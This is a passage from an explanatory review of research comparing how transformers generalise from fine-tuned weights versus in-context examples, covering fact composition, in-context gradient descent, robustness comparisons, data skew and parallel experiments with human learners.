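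After about 14,000 updates, the transformer had learned the training data but could answer at most 9.2% of new combinations. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them. This may be because combining facts takes less storage than memorising the answers. A lookup table would need 313,600 entries, 40,000 for the single facts and 273,600 for the combined facts (7.2 for each of the 38,000 single facts used in combinations). A network that finds Michelle in its lower layers and her year of birth in its upper layers needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries.

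The training data also included 2,000 single facts that never appeared in a combination. The transformer could not combine these even after two million updates. The researchers traced the failure to the network's upper layers. These layers hold no copy of a fact that has never served as the second step, because a copy there would not have helped answer any training question. The latent learning account predicts this kind of failure.

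The transformer generalised better on comparisons. To compare two people's ages, it retrieved both from the same lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. After long training, it could compare people whose ages had appeared in the training data only as single facts.

Wang and colleagues then made the comparisons harder by leaving out some people's ages. For example, if Ana is older than Ben, who is 50, and Carl is younger than Dora, who is 40, then Ana must be older than Carl. The transformer had to find such connections among thousands of facts, and got 99.3% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, depending on the model, the prompt and whether a search had first narrowed down the facts.

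The comparison favoured the weights, because the transformer had trained at great length on this one task, while the two language models had no practice at it and are far weaker than current models. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini often concluded that the answer could not be determined, which counted as wrong. Still, the transformer had inferred most of the missing ages, much as GPT-3.5 had inferred the hidden cities. In both cases, the hidden values helped to predict many training examples.

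*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes a more general argument for weights. It assumes that a model with retrieval can combine concepts in context only up to some limited accuracy. Suppose a model must handle all 4,950 pairs of 100 concepts, and it gets every stored pair right but only 60% of new ones. To reach 90% overall, it needs stored answers for three-quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700. Training on a modest number of examples might instead produce a rule in the weights that covers every pair. The conclusion depends on the assumed limit, which seems reasonable for the search among ages but not for reversals, where models do very well in context.

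Long training also probably doesn't teach a rule that applies to any new fact. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that reuse the same layers, so that a fact stored once should be available for both steps of combining two facts. After long training, these models could combine facts they had seen only singly. When the models were then taught 2,000 new facts, they could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a combination, but they failed when they needed one for the second step, even if they had found the right intermediate entity. To overcome this, they needed either another long phase of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

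## Whether the two biases still differ when the comparison is fair

Few of the comparisons so far were fair. The models often had different training histories, received different amounts of data or had to answer different kinds of question. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that generalising from weights differs deeply from generalising from context, since a transformer may learn from its prompt by carrying out gradient descent, the same procedure that changes its weights during training.

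### One gradient step in an attention layer

The argument is clearest for linear regression, where von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked it out in full. The context contains N examples, each an input vector xᵢ with a number yᵢ, and the model must predict the number for a new input x. A linear model predicts w · x, and its loss is half the average squared error on the examples. If w starts at zero, one gradient step of size η gives

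w = (η/N)(y₁x₁ + … + y_N x_N)

and the prediction for the new input becomes

w · x = (η/N)(y₁(x₁ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x))

Now take a linear attention layer, which uses the raw similarity scores and doesn't first turn them into positive numbers that add up to one. Its output is

v₁(k₁ · q) + … + v_N(k_N · q)

If each key is an example's input, each value is (η/N)yᵢ, and the query is the new input, the two formulas are identical. The layer then gives the same answer as a linear model after one step of training on the examples, although no weight in the transformer has changed.

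Training can find this solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks, each with ten examples and a newly drawn relation between inputs and outputs. On 10,000 further tasks, its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. Its weights also matched the constructed ones after a simple rescaling. Transformers with two or five such layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, but a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps described them well. The match was looser with standard attention. Von Oswald and colleagues restrict their conclusions to small transformers and simple regression problems.

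The two kinds of learning could generalise differently even if the match were perfect, because the result of gradient descent depends on how many steps it takes. For example, suppose that in the partial exposure test AX and AW have the label −1, BW has the label +1, and a linear model learns one score each for A, B, X and W. After one step from zero, the scores of A, B, X and W are in the proportion −2, 1, −1 and 0. The withheld combination BX therefore scores 1 − 1 = 0, a tie, which is the exemplar learner's answer. With η/N = 0.25, BX scores 0.125 after two steps and 0.25 after three. With enough steps it reaches 1, the same score as BW, which is the rule learner's answer.

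A transformer that performs one gradient step on its context would generalise from exemplars, while long training of the same linear model would produce a rule. The small transformers that Chan and colleagues tested may not have worked this way, since they had twelve layers and could in principle have run several steps. But the example shows that a transformer can learn from its context by gradient descent and still favour exemplars.

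A newer argument for equivalence does not rely on regression. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that, for a transformer block, processing a question with its context is equivalent to processing the question alone with a small change to the feedforward weights. A line of algebra shows why such a change exists. If the layer has weights W and receives a without the context and a + δ with it, then

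W(a + δ) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The update ΔW has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, but it depends on a, which differs between questions. Fine-tuning makes a single change that applies to every question, and the algebra does not imply that gradient training on the same text would produce ΔW. The equivalence is exact, but we can infer little from it about whether a model would draw the same conclusions from a fact in its prompt as from fine-tuning on that fact.

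### Do pretrained models learn this way?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first, which von Oswald and colleagues showed, is that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its context. The second is that language models acquire such weights from ordinary pretraining. The regression experiments do not support the second claim, because their transformers were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on.

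Shen and colleagues also object that the constructed weights are much sparser than real ones. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, the construction would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. This objection is weak because a model could store the inputs and outputs in a different coordinate system and do the same computation with dense matrices.

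Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the loss over all the examples before it updates, so their order makes no difference. If learning from the prompt were equivalent, order would make no difference there either. But when they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably.

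This argument applies to gradient descent on all the examples at once, and is weaker if the steps go through the examples in order. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with two common optimisers whose results can depend on order, and the prompted model was still significantly more sensitive to order. This rules out a close match with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with some other step-by-step procedure that gives more weight to certain positions in the prompt.

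They then compared the outputs directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes over one to eight examples and gave it the same examples in a prompt. Prompting was usually more accurate, and fine-tuning needed far more data to catch up:

| Task | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 42% | 69% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49% | 75% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 36% | 65% |

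The scoring made fine-tuning look worse than guessing. An answer counted as correct only if the right label was the model's most likely token out of its whole vocabulary, so a model could score 36% on a task with two labels. Some of these errors may have been failures to produce either label.

Shen and colleagues also checked how many of the ten most likely tokens the fine-tuned and prompted models shared. The overlap was smaller than that between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But fine-tuned models that differed only in step size and number of training passes usually had little overlap with one another too, so a low overlap cannot show that prompting works by a different procedure from fine-tuning.

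Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis, which seems right. They could not test every part of the model that might be performing gradient descent, and they tested the strongest version of the claim, that the equivalence holds for any pretrained model and any task. They do show that fine-tuning a language model on a few examples and prompting it with them are not interchangeable in practice.

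### The dispute over robustness

Other researchers set the mechanism aside and asked which method copes better with unfamiliar data. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, evaluated more than 350 models. They adapted the models with SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on 15 other datasets, with questions about Amazon reviews, medical articles and film plots, for example. Their measure was

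effective robustness = score on the other datasets − score expected from the SQuAD result

The expected score comes from the trend among fully fine-tuned models. Suppose fine-tuned models that score 80 on SQuAD typically score 55 elsewhere. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and 62 elsewhere then has an effective robustness of 7.

Models that learned from examples in their prompts were clearly above the trend. But a model can be above the trend because its performance drops little on new data, even if it doesn't perform well there. The best fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher than the best prompted model on SQuAD and about the same on the 15 other datasets, so the prompted model's smaller drop was no reason to prefer it.

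The models also differed in more than how they learned the task. They had different architectures and pretraining data, and ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Among fine-tuned models, those that trained on a few examples and wrote out their answers were more robust than those with a new output layer for marking the answer in the passage. For several GPT models, robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. This looks more like a gradual effect of specialising in SQuAD than a fixed difference between weights and context.

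In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) made the comparison more even. They used seven sizes of OPT model, all pretrained on the same data, and gave each model 16 examples, either in the prompt or through 40 passes of fine-tuning. In the main tasks, RTE and a similar dataset called MNLI, the model had to decide whether one sentence implies another. The researchers then tested the models on pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although the two sentences have nearly the same words.

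Small models did poorly on the misleading pairs with either method, and the differences at equal size were at most three percentage points. The larger models gave the following advantages for fine-tuning:

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 12 points | 9 points |
| 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

Fine-tuning was ahead at two sizes and level at the largest. This contradicts the view that fine-tuning inherently generalises worse to unfamiliar data. Mosbach and colleagues go further and conclude that, for the largest model, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar data. That conclusion seems to depend on how they chose among the versions of the model saved during fine-tuning. The figures in the table come from versions chosen for accuracy on familiar data. The stronger conclusion fits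 the results for versions chosen by their scores on the misleading pairs, which means the test data influenced which version was used.

Choosing this way is somewhat realistic. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 of the misleading pairs were enough to identify a good version, and a developer might well have that many. But a developer who had them could also put some in the prompt.

The results varied greatly with the choice of the 16 examples. On a third task, recognising paraphrased questions, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer, so that task provides little evidence about either method. With another model family, Pythia, fine-tuning was significantly better on the misleading pairs for most model sizes.

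Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, used problems with a hidden shortcut and reached the opposite conclusion. In the arithmetic problem (7 × 3 − 21) × (48 / 6 + 5 × 19) + 4, for example, the first bracket is zero, so the second doesn't need to be worked out. If every problem has a term like this, a model that has learned the pattern can skip most of the work. Other tasks used code with irrelevant functions, logical formulas with parts that are always true or always false, and relations among entities, most of which don't matter.

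Seven models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters were tested both with up to 32 solved problems in the prompt and after fine-tuning on 1,600. Prompting gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning in all 21 comparisons on code, logic and relation problems. For example, Yi-6B got 98.0% of relation problems right with examples in its prompt and 52.5% after fine-tuning.

On arithmetic, however, fine-tuning did better than examples in the prompt with four of the seven models, by 21 to 40 percentage points. Yin and colleagues describe this as a slight advantage limited to the Qwen models, but the gaps are large and the four models include Yi-6B. Examples in the prompt even lowered Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy, from 78.0% to 67.9%.

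The fine-tuned models also had little chance to learn, because they trained for only one pass over the data, or 200 updates in batches of eight. Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 66.3% on logic both before and after fine-tuning, and its scores on code and relations changed by about one point. When training changes a model this little, the results provide little evidence about how training generalises.

### Three conditions for a fair test

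Ghosh and colleagues blame such contradictions on uneven comparisons. They point out that Yin and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass and Awadalla and colleagues for two to five. They propose three conditions for a fair test:

1. The task must be precisely defined, so that it is clear what counts as correct and what counts as unfamiliar. Models shouldn't have met the data in pretraining, and the result shouldn't depend on how well they interpret an instruction.
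2. Both methods must receive the same examples, and each must run at its best setting.
3. The measure must mean the same thing for both methods.

To satisfy the first condition, Ghosh and colleagues invented six languages by combining two grammars with three alphabets. Each grammar rule replaces a symbol with one of two sequences, chosen at random, until only digits remain. For instance, one symbol becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, learned from 1 to 1,024 strings, without instructions. For each number of strings, Ghosh and colleagues compared the best result from up to 50 passes of fine-tuning with the best from up to 16 repetitions in the prompt.

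The third condition is the hardest to meet. Loss on new strings from the language can be a misleading measure, because as the models saw more examples, their loss fell on both correct strings and incorrect strings that closely resembled them. The loss is also computed under different conditions for the two methods, since one changes the weights and the other puts a long prompt in front of the string.

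Ghosh and colleagues therefore test whether a model gives correct strings a lower loss than strings with one wrong edit. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random correct string has a lower loss than a random incorrect one. For example, if three correct strings have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, and two incorrect strings have losses of 1.4 and 1.8, the correct string has the lower loss in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC would stay the same if the prompt added 0.5 to every loss, which makes it suitable for comparing the two methods, but it would not correct for a prompt that affected some strings more than others.

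On new strings from the language they had learned, fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones in most cases. Every model reached an AUC above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. How well prompting worked depended heavily on the model. With up to 32 examples, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Newer and larger models were not always better. For example, Llama-2-7B did better than Llama-3.1-8B.

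Prompting also depended more on the alphabet than fine-tuning did. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining data, prompting gave its worst results, while fine-tuning was much less affected. This fits the earlier finding that nonsense names made it harder for Gemini to use facts in its prompt. In both cases, models used their context less well when the material was unfamiliar.

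### What the tie on unfamiliar languages means

To test generalisation to unfamiliar data, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar. Fine-tuning and prompting now did about equally well, and both did well only on the language with a single changed rule. However, it is not clear that a good learner should succeed at this test. The training strings give no sign that a rule will change or what it will change to, so a learner that had mastered the original grammar would have good reason to reject many strings from the altered one.

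Reversals and syllogisms differ from altered grammars because the information given determines the right answer, and the only question is whether the model can reach it. Equal performance on altered grammars is therefore not evidence that the model draws the same inferences from the same facts under both methods.

Ghosh and colleagues also repeated their comparison on MNLI, treating sentence pairs from a different genre of text as unfamiliar. Fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar genres. They attribute the discrepancy to the vagueness of natural datasets, where a new genre may not be a new task. That is plausible, but it also means the tie may be specific to altered grammars.

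Finally, Ghosh and colleagues compared the inductive biases directly by calculating the correlation between each test string's loss under fine-tuning and its loss under prompting. A high correlation means that the same strings tend to be easy or hard under both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two methods have similar biases when the model has only partly learned a language, and that the biases diverge as its proficiency rises.

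The correlation between the two methods' losses can fall even when the methods disagree no more than before. Suppose each method's loss is the sum of a shared part with a variance of 4 and an unrelated error with a variance of 1. The correlation is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If learning reduces the variance of the shared part to 1, the correlation drops to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, although the errors haven't changed. This could well happen here, since a model that has learned the grammar should no longer have much higher loss on some correct strings than on others of similar probability. Fine-tuning's lead also grows with the number of examples, so the comparison is increasingly between a good learner and a weaker one. The falling correlation therefore can't establish that the biases diverge, though they may.

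### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

A stronger test would hold accuracy equal and look at which mistakes each method makes. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, came close to this with a very simple task. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each label is one of two nonsense words, "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs on a square, a straight line separates the labels. The angle of the line determines the task:

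| Angle of the line | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| 0° | the second number alone |
| 90° | the first number alone |
| 45° | which number is larger |
| 30° or 60° | a weighted combination of the two |

The main model was Llama3-8B. For each number of examples, up to 200 per label, the researchers either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. They then recorded the model's answers for all 10,000 possible pairs, so they could see how it had generalised as well as how often it was right.

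In the main comparison, on a 30° line, accuracy was similar and rose at a similar speed. The fine-tuned model was more confident. But the maps looked different, especially after only a few examples.

The prompted model tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number in the same position. For example, if one pair starting with 37 was labelled "Baz", the model tended to label other pairs starting with 37 "Baz" too, which shows up as a stripe across the map. Its boundary between labels also tended towards a 45° line, as if the task were to decide which number is larger. Traces of both tendencies remained after 200 examples per label, when overall accuracy had levelled off.

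Confavreux and colleagues checked this interpretation by changing the angle. The stripes should help at 0° and 90°, and the comparison of sizes should help at 45°. Over 20 repetitions per angle, the prompted model did best at these three angles. The lines fitted to its answers were too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°, so its answers were shifted towards the diagonal in both cases. Fine-tuned models also did better at 0°, 45° and 90°, but their answers shifted less towards the diagonal.

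The stripes resemble exemplar-based generalisation because they depend on matching particular examples, though on one number rather than overall similarity. Comparing the two numbers is a rule, which the model must have brought from pretraining. So generalisation from context doesn't show a single bias towards rules or exemplars in this experiment. The model seems to try several familiar ways of answering, and the examples only partly determine which one it uses.

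The order of the examples had an even stronger effect. When the examples in the prompt strictly alternated between the two labels, starting with label 1, the model continued the alternation and ignored the numbers. It gave label 1 to every pair it was asked about, even pairs that the prompt listed with label 2. This happened in all ten sets of examples. Repeating patterns of eight labels had little or no effect.

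This is a real difference in behaviour, but it may not be a difference in bias. Both methods receive the same examples, but only the prompt also gives their order. A prompt with alternating labels fits two hypotheses, one about the numbers and one about the order, and the order predicts the next label perfectly. Fine-tuning on separate examples never shows the model one example after another, so the model can't learn the alternation. Giving both methods equal data, in the sense that Ghosh and colleagues propose, does not remove this asymmetry. Random ordering doesn't remove it either, but it makes the order useless for predicting labels.

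The researchers also found the stripes and the pull towards the diagonal in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, particularly after few examples. Several of these newer or larger models learned the task less well than Llama3-8B. Similar but weaker biases appeared when adjectives from "abysmal" to "amazing" replaced the numbers, and the general pattern held for a task that no straight line can solve. The biases are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, although all the tasks were variations on the same design.

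### Inside the two models

Confavreux and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity at the last token before the answer, for all 10,000 inputs, after 200 examples per label. Activity in the early layers was alike in both models. By the middle layers, activity in the fine-tuned model had collapsed into two clusters pointing in opposite directions, one for each label, and pairs of numbers with the same label had become almost indistinguishable. In the prompted model, activity continued to differ from input to input through all the layers.

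In the prompted model's activity, pairs it had already seen in its prompt also resembled one another, whatever their labels, more than they resembled new pairs with the same label. We would expect this if the model was checking each new pair for a match with its examples, which would fit the stripes in its answers.

The collapse grew stronger as fine-tuning continued, even after accuracy had stopped improving, so its size partly reflects the length of training. But overtraining was not the only cause, since the collapse appeared as performance rose. Training small additions to the weights, rather than the weights themselves, made it milder. Freezing the matrix that converts the model's final activity into token probabilities did not remove it. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast between fine-tuning and prompting.

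Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise poorly, because a model that keeps only the label has nothing else to use for another task. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The collapse did no visible harm on the number task. A rule learner should discard irrelevant detail, so a collapse is a fault only if a later question needs that detail. The reversal experiments use questions of that kind, but nobody has yet shown that the same collapse causes those failures.

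### Which disagreements remain

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things under different conditions:

| Study | What it measured | What differed besides weights and context |
|---|---|---|
| Awadalla and colleagues | drop in score on other datasets | model size, architecture, pretraining data |
| Mosbach and colleagues | accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | choice among saved versions of the model |
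| Yin and colleagues | accuracy on problems with a shortcut | 1,600 examples in one pass, against up to 32 |
| Shen and colleagues | accuracy and likeliest next tokens | settings for fine-tuning on very few examples |
| Ghosh and colleagues | ranking of correct and incorrect strings | range of settings to choose the best from |
| Confavreux and colleagues | map of answers and internal activity | visible order of the examples |

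The first two studies' results on robustness are mostly compatible, because a fine-tuned model can lose more points on unfamiliar data than a prompted one and still score higher there. When the models are the same size, there is no good evidence that fine-tuning for a classification task inherently generalises worse than prompting.

The amount of training explains much of the remaining difference. One pass over 1,600 problems left some models almost unchanged, while 200 passes over eight examples risks overfitting. Fine-tuning did best with repeated passes over hundreds of varied strings. It needs more examples than prompting, which matters in practice, but this affects how fast a model learns rather than how it generalises afterwards.

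These studies also test each method on its own, although developers can combine them by fine-tuning a model with examples in its prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrast Matters* for tasks such as translation and writing database queries. When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using related examples in the prompt. When the examples were always as similar as possible to the current case, the models learned less in their weights and became somewhat more prone to copying. A mixture of random and similar examples preserved both the learning in the weights and the ability to use the prompt. How well a fine-tuned model uses its context therefore depends partly on how its trainers chose the examples.

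Two disagreements are harder to explain away. In one, Confavreux and colleagues used the same model and examples for both methods and got similar accuracy, but the prompted model's mistakes more closely followed tendencies learned in pretraining. Average accuracy would not have shown this difference, which is a good reason to distrust any claim, based only on similar scores, that the two methods generalise alike.

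The other is the failure on reversals and some syllogisms after fine-tuning. The same model succeeds when the facts are in its prompt, so a difference between models doesn't explain the failure. Too little training doesn't explain it either, since much longer training on one direction of a fact still doesn't teach the other. The classification and grammar tasks could not have revealed this failure, because their test questions are of the same kind as their training questions.

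## What makes transformers and people rely on memory or on context

If a company trains a model on last year's price list and pastes this year's list into the prompt, the model can answer a question about a price from its weights or from its context, which give different answers. Which source it relies on depends largely on its training data. People who learn from similar data make a similar choice, though the resemblance has limits.

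### Bursts and rare items

Natural text is bursty, meaning that a word or name tends to appear in clusters. A surname that is rare across a newspaper may occur ten times in one article. In their Omniglot experiments, Chan and colleagues varied how bursty the training data was. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labelled images in the context showed the same character as the query. Another three showed a second character, so a network could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the images were drawn at random from 1,600 characters. The query's character appeared in the context of only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the context rarely helped the network label the query.

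Each character kept one label throughout training, so a network could solve a bursty sequence from its weights or its context. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the transformers learned better from context and answered less well from their weights. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. The drop in how often each character appeared only partly explains this, because networks with 1,600 characters were slower to learn the labels even after the same number of exposures to each character. LSTMs of the same size never learned from context at any of the settings the researchers tried.

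Natural data is also skewed, with a few very common items and many rare ones. A Zipf distribution describes this with an exponent α. If there are N items and x is an item's rank, from 1 for the most common, its probability is

p(x) = (1/x^α) / (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α)

With only four items, the probabilities are:

| α | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
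| 1 | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 70% | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 0.4% |

When Chan and colleagues used 12,800 characters, the transformers learned only from context at α = 0 and relied increasingly on their weights as α rose. At α = 1, they labelled new characters well from context and the ten most common characters well from their weights. Both could be useful because, by the formula, the ten most common characters make up about 29% of the data at α = 1, which gives a network many chances to store their labels, while thousands of others remain rare. Word frequencies in many languages also follow a Zipf distribution with α close to 1, although the best value for a transformer may depend on how it is trained.

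### Learning from context can fade

A transformer that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) made every Omniglot sequence bursty, so the context alone was enough to solve the training task. They then trained for up to 50 million updates, 100 times as many as in the earlier experiments. Accuracy on the context test rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy from the weights slowly increased.

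Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn from context. More characters made it fade more slowly, and a skew of α = 1 delayed the whole process, but at α = 2 the networks never learned from context. L2 regularisation seemed to prevent the fading. The models with reused layers that Kapl and colleagues tested also lost less of the ability, but they learned less in their weights than a standard model of the same depth.

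The strategy that takes over can still depend on the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with two labelled characters and a query. Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context and asked about X, the network answered 25 early in training, as the context implied. Later it answered 24, the label it had stored. But if 24 did not appear in the context, it did barely better than chance. The network used its stored knowledge of X's label only to choose among the labels in the context.

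Both strategies used the same second-layer attention heads to copy a label to the output, and only the first layer changed. In the early strategy, first-layer heads attached each image to the label after it, as in an induction circuit, so the second layer could find the label by its image. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the label itself, and the second layer found the label by its identity. The researchers conclude that the later strategy, which developed slowly, helped the early one emerge because the two share copying heads. In-context learning no longer faded when the query was exactly the same drawing as its match in the context.

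*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a more general explanation for networks that train on a limited set of tasks. Memorising those tasks gives the lowest training loss, but a partly learned version of the memorising solution is close to the generalising one, so a network generalises before it memorises them. This is compatible with the account by Wurgaft and colleagues, in which simplicity matters most early in training and lower loss matters more later.

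### When the weights and the context disagree

The Omniglot tests use only images and labels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, studied the same choice in text. They trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, with details such as a birth city and a university. They tested whether the models could recall these details and whether they could read the same kinds of details from a paragraph about someone new. They also tested which detail the models used when a stored one conflicted with one in the context.

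If each document contained only one paragraph, the models learned to recall details but not to read them from context. If it contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order, the models learned both skills. When the context contradicted what they had stored, they followed the context, even if they were confident of the stored detail. The researchers then changed 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs, so that the context was occasionally wrong. The models now relied on their weights in a conflict, but they also lost much of their ability to read about new people, and their accuracy on that task fell to 31.5%.

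A skewed distribution prevented most of this loss. When some people appeared much more often than others, with α = 1, the models still read 84.0% of new details correctly. When their weights and the context conflicted, they came to rely on their weights for the most common 5% of people and on the context for the rarest 5%. With a skewed distribution but without the occasional errors, the models mostly followed the context, however confident they were.

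These results can be reconciled with the Omniglot experiments, where skew reduced learning from context, if a transformer keeps using its context as long as enough items are too rare to memorise. At α = 0, the Omniglot networks had not memorised their 12,800 characters, so the context was always useful, and a strong skew left too few rare characters. The models of invented people had memorised all 50,000 when everyone was equally common, and a moderate skew kept some of them rare. The best skew therefore depends on how much a model can memorise during training. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) also finds that heavier-tailed distributions, which contain more rare items, help a model identify the right task from its context but harm generalisation when training data is limited.

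### The "+3 steps" task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) asked whether people respond to training data in the same way. They tested 530 people across several experiments. On each trial, a participant saw an image in the centre of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven images alternating with seven digits. The participant had to press the correct digit from 0 to 9.

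During training, a copy of the central image was always somewhere in the ring, and the correct digit was three positions clockwise from it. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. Each image also kept the same digit throughout, so participants could either work out the "+3 steps" rule or memorise the digits. After 150 training trials, they took three tests of 30 trials each, without feedback:

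| Test | Central image | Copy in the ring? | How to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | new | yes | apply the rule |
| Memory | seen in training | no | recall its digit |
| Conflict | seen in training | yes, with a different digit | rule and memory give different answers |

Four groups of about 30 people trained with α = 0, 1, 2 or 4. The transformers had two attention layers with one head each and learned the same task from vectors instead of pictures. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

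| Accuracy | Uniform data (α = 0) | Most skewed data (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| People, context test | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| People, memory test | 7.3% | 97.4% |
| Transformers, context test | about 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, memory test | about 10% | about 100% |

All the human groups did about equally well by the end of training, but they had learned to answer in different ways. In the conflict test, people followed the rule after uniform training and relied more on memory after more skewed training. Both people and transformers switched strategy near α = 1. A preregistered replication with 120 new participants gave the same pattern.

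The result is solid, but the training trials make it less surprising. At α = 0, participants saw 150 different images once each, so they had little chance to memorise any of them. At α = 4, one image appeared as the query in 139 of the 150 trials, another in nine and a third in two. Participants could be right in 93% of training trials by learning a single digit, so they had little reason to look for a rule. The memory test drew its images with the same frequencies, so a person who remembered two digits could expect to score about 99%. The experiment shows that people and transformers adopt the strategy that their training makes worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that learning one strategy prevents them from learning the other.

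The shared switching point is also approximate. The experiment with people covered only four values of α, and the best balance for transformers depends on the training setup.

### A mixture that teaches both strategies

At α = 1, the transformers on average seemed to have learned some of each strategy, but the individual networks had mostly specialised in one. Across all values of α, only 6.7% of the transformers were above chance on both tests, and these did poorly, whereas about 4% of people did well on both. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield therefore question whether a single network learns both strategies at α = 1. Their own transformers did not, even when larger, but the models of invented people in the study by Kim and colleagues did. Different training setups may explain the disagreement.

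A mixed distribution worked better. In a second experiment, half of the 120 training trials used images drawn uniformly and half used images drawn with α = 2, so there were a few images worth memorising and many that appeared only once. The 50 participants averaged 65.6% on the context test and 57.4% on the memory test.

Two groups of specialists could produce the same averages, so the researchers calculated a double learning index for each person. If c is accuracy on the context test and m is accuracy on the memory test,

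index = (c − 0.1)/0.9 × (m − 0.1)/0.9

The index is 0 for someone who scores 100% on one test and 10% on the other, and about 0.6 for someone who scores 80% on both. The index averaged 0.27 after mixed training, 0.08 after training at α = 2, and −0.02 after uniform training. Seventeen of the 50 people (34%) and 31 of 50 transformers (62%) did well on both tests.

The third experiment changed the order of the trials. One group of 50 people started with 60 trials of varied images and then had 60 trials with many repetitions. Another group had the repetitive trials first. The group that started with varied images did better on the context test and equally well on the memory test, as the researchers had predicted. Apparently, people who have found the rule can still memorise digits, but starting by memorising makes the rule harder to discover.

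This effect is less certain than the effect of α. The difference in the double learning index was only just significant, and its Bayes factor of about 1 means that the data favoured neither a difference nor its absence. Two other groups alternated between varied and repetitive blocks, and neither differed significantly from the group that started with varied images. So the evidence supports the claim that starting with repetition is worse, but not that people need varied examples first.

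With either order, the transformers learned the strategy that suited the first half of training, then lost it while learning the other. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new gradient updates overwrite what earlier ones stored.

### Blocked and interleaved examples

The order of examples can have opposite effects on different tasks. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) starts from an experiment in which people sorted stimuli into two categories. In a rule-like task, one feature, such as the length of a line, decides the category. In a "rotated" task, the border between the categories is tilted by 45 degrees, so the category depends on both length and orientation, and the rule is hard to put into words. Learners see the examples either blocked, with all of one category before the other, or interleaved in random order.

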